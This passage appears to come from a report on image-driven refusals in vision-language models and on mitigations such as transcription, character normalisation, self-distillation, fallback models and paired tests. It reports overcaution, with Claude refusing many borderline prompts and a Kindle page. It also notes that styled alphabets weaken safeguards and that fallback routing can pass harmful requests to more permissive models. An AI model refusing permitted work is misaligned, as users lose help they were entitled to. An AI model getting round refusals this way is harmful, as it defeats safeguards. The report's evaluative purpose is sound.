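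Accuracy also depends on whether the model copies the text and answers in the same reply. On school maths problems, Sun and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B was right 40% of the time when it received a picture with a typed instruction. This fell to 18% when it had to copy the words and solve the problem in one reply, and rose to 95% when it copied first and answered in a separate step.

Transcribing the text in a separate step before answering didn't help every model. GPT-5.2 scored 85% when it worked directly from the picture, 78% when it transcribed and answered in one reply, and 68% when it did them in two steps. Several models also failed every coding task after two-step transcription, perhaps because the transcript lost the indentation that Python needs. Transcription may work poorly for screenshots of code.

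None of these tests measured refusals. Still, there is a good reason to expect transcription to reduce them on models that refuse more with an image, because the image is gone by the time the model decides. Three details could spoil the result:

- A language model that does the transcribing may itself refuse, as Claude did with a page from a Kindle book. Dedicated text-recognition software doesn't have this problem.
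- A note telling the model that the text came from an attached file could cause refusals of its own, since merely mentioning an attachment did so on Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- The product can't drop the picture if the question is about more than its words, such as whether a pill matches the description on its packet.

Whether removing a white image makes a model safer depends on the model. The image stopped Claude's harmful answers, so removing it would remove that protection. It led Pixtral 12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B to give more harmful answers, so removing it should make them safer.

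For a blind reader, a full transcript would be better than the changing summaries that VoiceOver gave of the Sans AI page, because the reader could search and quote it. But The Inclusive Lens objects that text recognition loses headings, links and reading order, and shifts the work onto the disabled person. If the AI product does the transcribing, the user has less work, but the structure is still lost. Publishing real text would avoid both problems.

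### Normalising characters

A product can also convert styled Unicode letters to ordinary ones before they reach the model, as some tokenizers already do. This would prevent any refusal caused by the styling alone.

This argument is based on how the conversion works rather than on a measured drop in refusals. The conversion would probably cause models to miss little additional harm, and it may even improve safety, because Daniel and Pal found that styled alphabets tended to weaken models' safeguards. But it can damage some harmless text. For example, the standard conversion turns "x²" into "x2", which changes the meaning of a maths question. A developer could avoid this by converting only the styled alphabets.

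Normalising characters doesn't help with images, backticks or display fonts. It also can't recover the text of a Sans AI document, because its character codes are random and only the document's own font maps them to letters.

### Training a model to treat text and pictures alike

Besides transcribing or normalising the input, a developer can change the model itself. Sun and colleagues did this with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers. They gave the model typed questions and kept the worked solutions that reached the right answer. They then trained it to produce those solutions when shown pictures of the same questions.

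This training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on pictures of school maths problems from 31% to 93%, while its accuracy on typed problems stayed at about 94%. For InternVL3-8B, the accuracy gap between typed problems and pictures shrank from 35 points to less than one. The training also helped with some tests it hadn't covered. After InternVL3-8B was trained on maths problems alone, its score on pictures of general exam questions rose from 34% to 68%.

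These are large improvements in accuracy, but Sun and colleagues didn't measure refusals before or after the training. The same method could in principle make refusals more consistent between typed requests and those that involve images. A developer would record how the model responds to harmless and harmful typed requests, then train it to respond the same way when those requests come with an image or as a picture of the text.

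The main danger is that the model would copy its own mistakes. Claude's responses to typed requests include both needless refusals and harmful answers, so a model that copied them perfectly would make both mistakes with pictures too. Filtering out wrong solutions changed the result by only about one point in the maths experiment, but filtering would help much more with refusals, because unfiltered training would teach the model to give harmful answers to pictures.

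Training on harmless examples alone could also weaken refusals of harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which training a vision-language model on a narrow task sharply changed its safety behaviour. Self-distillation intended to reduce refusals should therefore include harmful requests in both the training and the tests.

Consistency training, a related idea, penalises a model for responding differently to two versions of the same request, instead of teaching it to copy good typed answers. Applied to refusals, it would target the difference between formats, but it would not make either response right. Claude could satisfy the penalty by refusing 63% of borderline prompts in both formats, which would be worse for everyone who types. The training would need a second goal, such as a high Youden's J, to improve decisions in both formats. As with normalisation, the case for using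 it against format-driven refusals rests on argument rather than measurement.

### Passing the request to another model

When one model refuses a request, a product can send it to another. Anthropic's documentation recommends this for requests that a safety classifier has blocked, and warns that retrying the same model usually leads to another refusal. In the informal exam test of Fable 5, the fallback model answered every question that the classifier had blocked.

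This kind of fallback may not help with refusals that images cause. It starts only when a classifier stops a response, so it would miss refusals that the model writes itself, as Qwen3-VL-8B did. To catch those, a developer would have to check the text of each response for refusals, and the judges that do this make errors.

Someone who processes many documents at once could easily miss refusals. According to Anthropic, a refused request in a batch comes back marked as succeeded. An archive that submits 10,000 scanned pages could therefore see all of them marked as succeeded even if the model refused several hundred.

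Fallback can also produce more harmful answers, because the second model may answer a harmful request that the first refused. This makes the system about as permissive as its most permissive model. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.6 received requests with a white image, and any it refused went to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pair would refuse at most 13% of the borderline prompts, instead of Claude's 63%, but could give harmful answers to as many as 13% of the harmful prompts, instead of none.

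If the image contains only words, it may be better to replace it with a transcript and retry with the same model. That would remove only the influence of the format and leave the model's handling of typed requests unchanged. The harmful-answer rate would then be close to the model's rate for typed text, which is 18% for Claude on these prompts.

### Testing formats before release

Paired tests are the only measure here that has already proved useful on refusals, though they don't reduce refusals by themselves. Zhang and colleagues found the jump between Qwen2.5-VL-7B and its successor with just 100 prompts in two formats. A test that used only typed prompts would have missed the change. A developer could run the same comparison in an afternoon before releasing a new version.

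A release test should include both harmful and borderline-benign prompts on many topics, since the effect can differ a lot between topics. The images should include scans, screenshots and ordinary photographs with glare and crooked lines. Blind users could supply some of the photographs, since developers are unlikely to guess what those would look like.

The developer should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two formats are equivalent, because a small test can miss a real difference. Zhang and colleagues compared the same Gemma model on two hosting systems and reported that the 95% intervals for the difference all lay within 10 points of zero. A release test could use the same method with a narrower limit and more prompts.

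After release, the company can count refusals separately for requests with and without images. In the traffic example, where a tenth of the questions had images, the overall refusal rate hardly changed. But the 1,000 questions with images would produce about 50 refusals a day, compared with about 25 for every 1,000 typed questions, and the company would notice a gap that large within a day or two. The gap wouldn't prove that the images caused the extra refusals, since people may attach images to different kinds of questions, but the company would know to run a paired test on requests with images.
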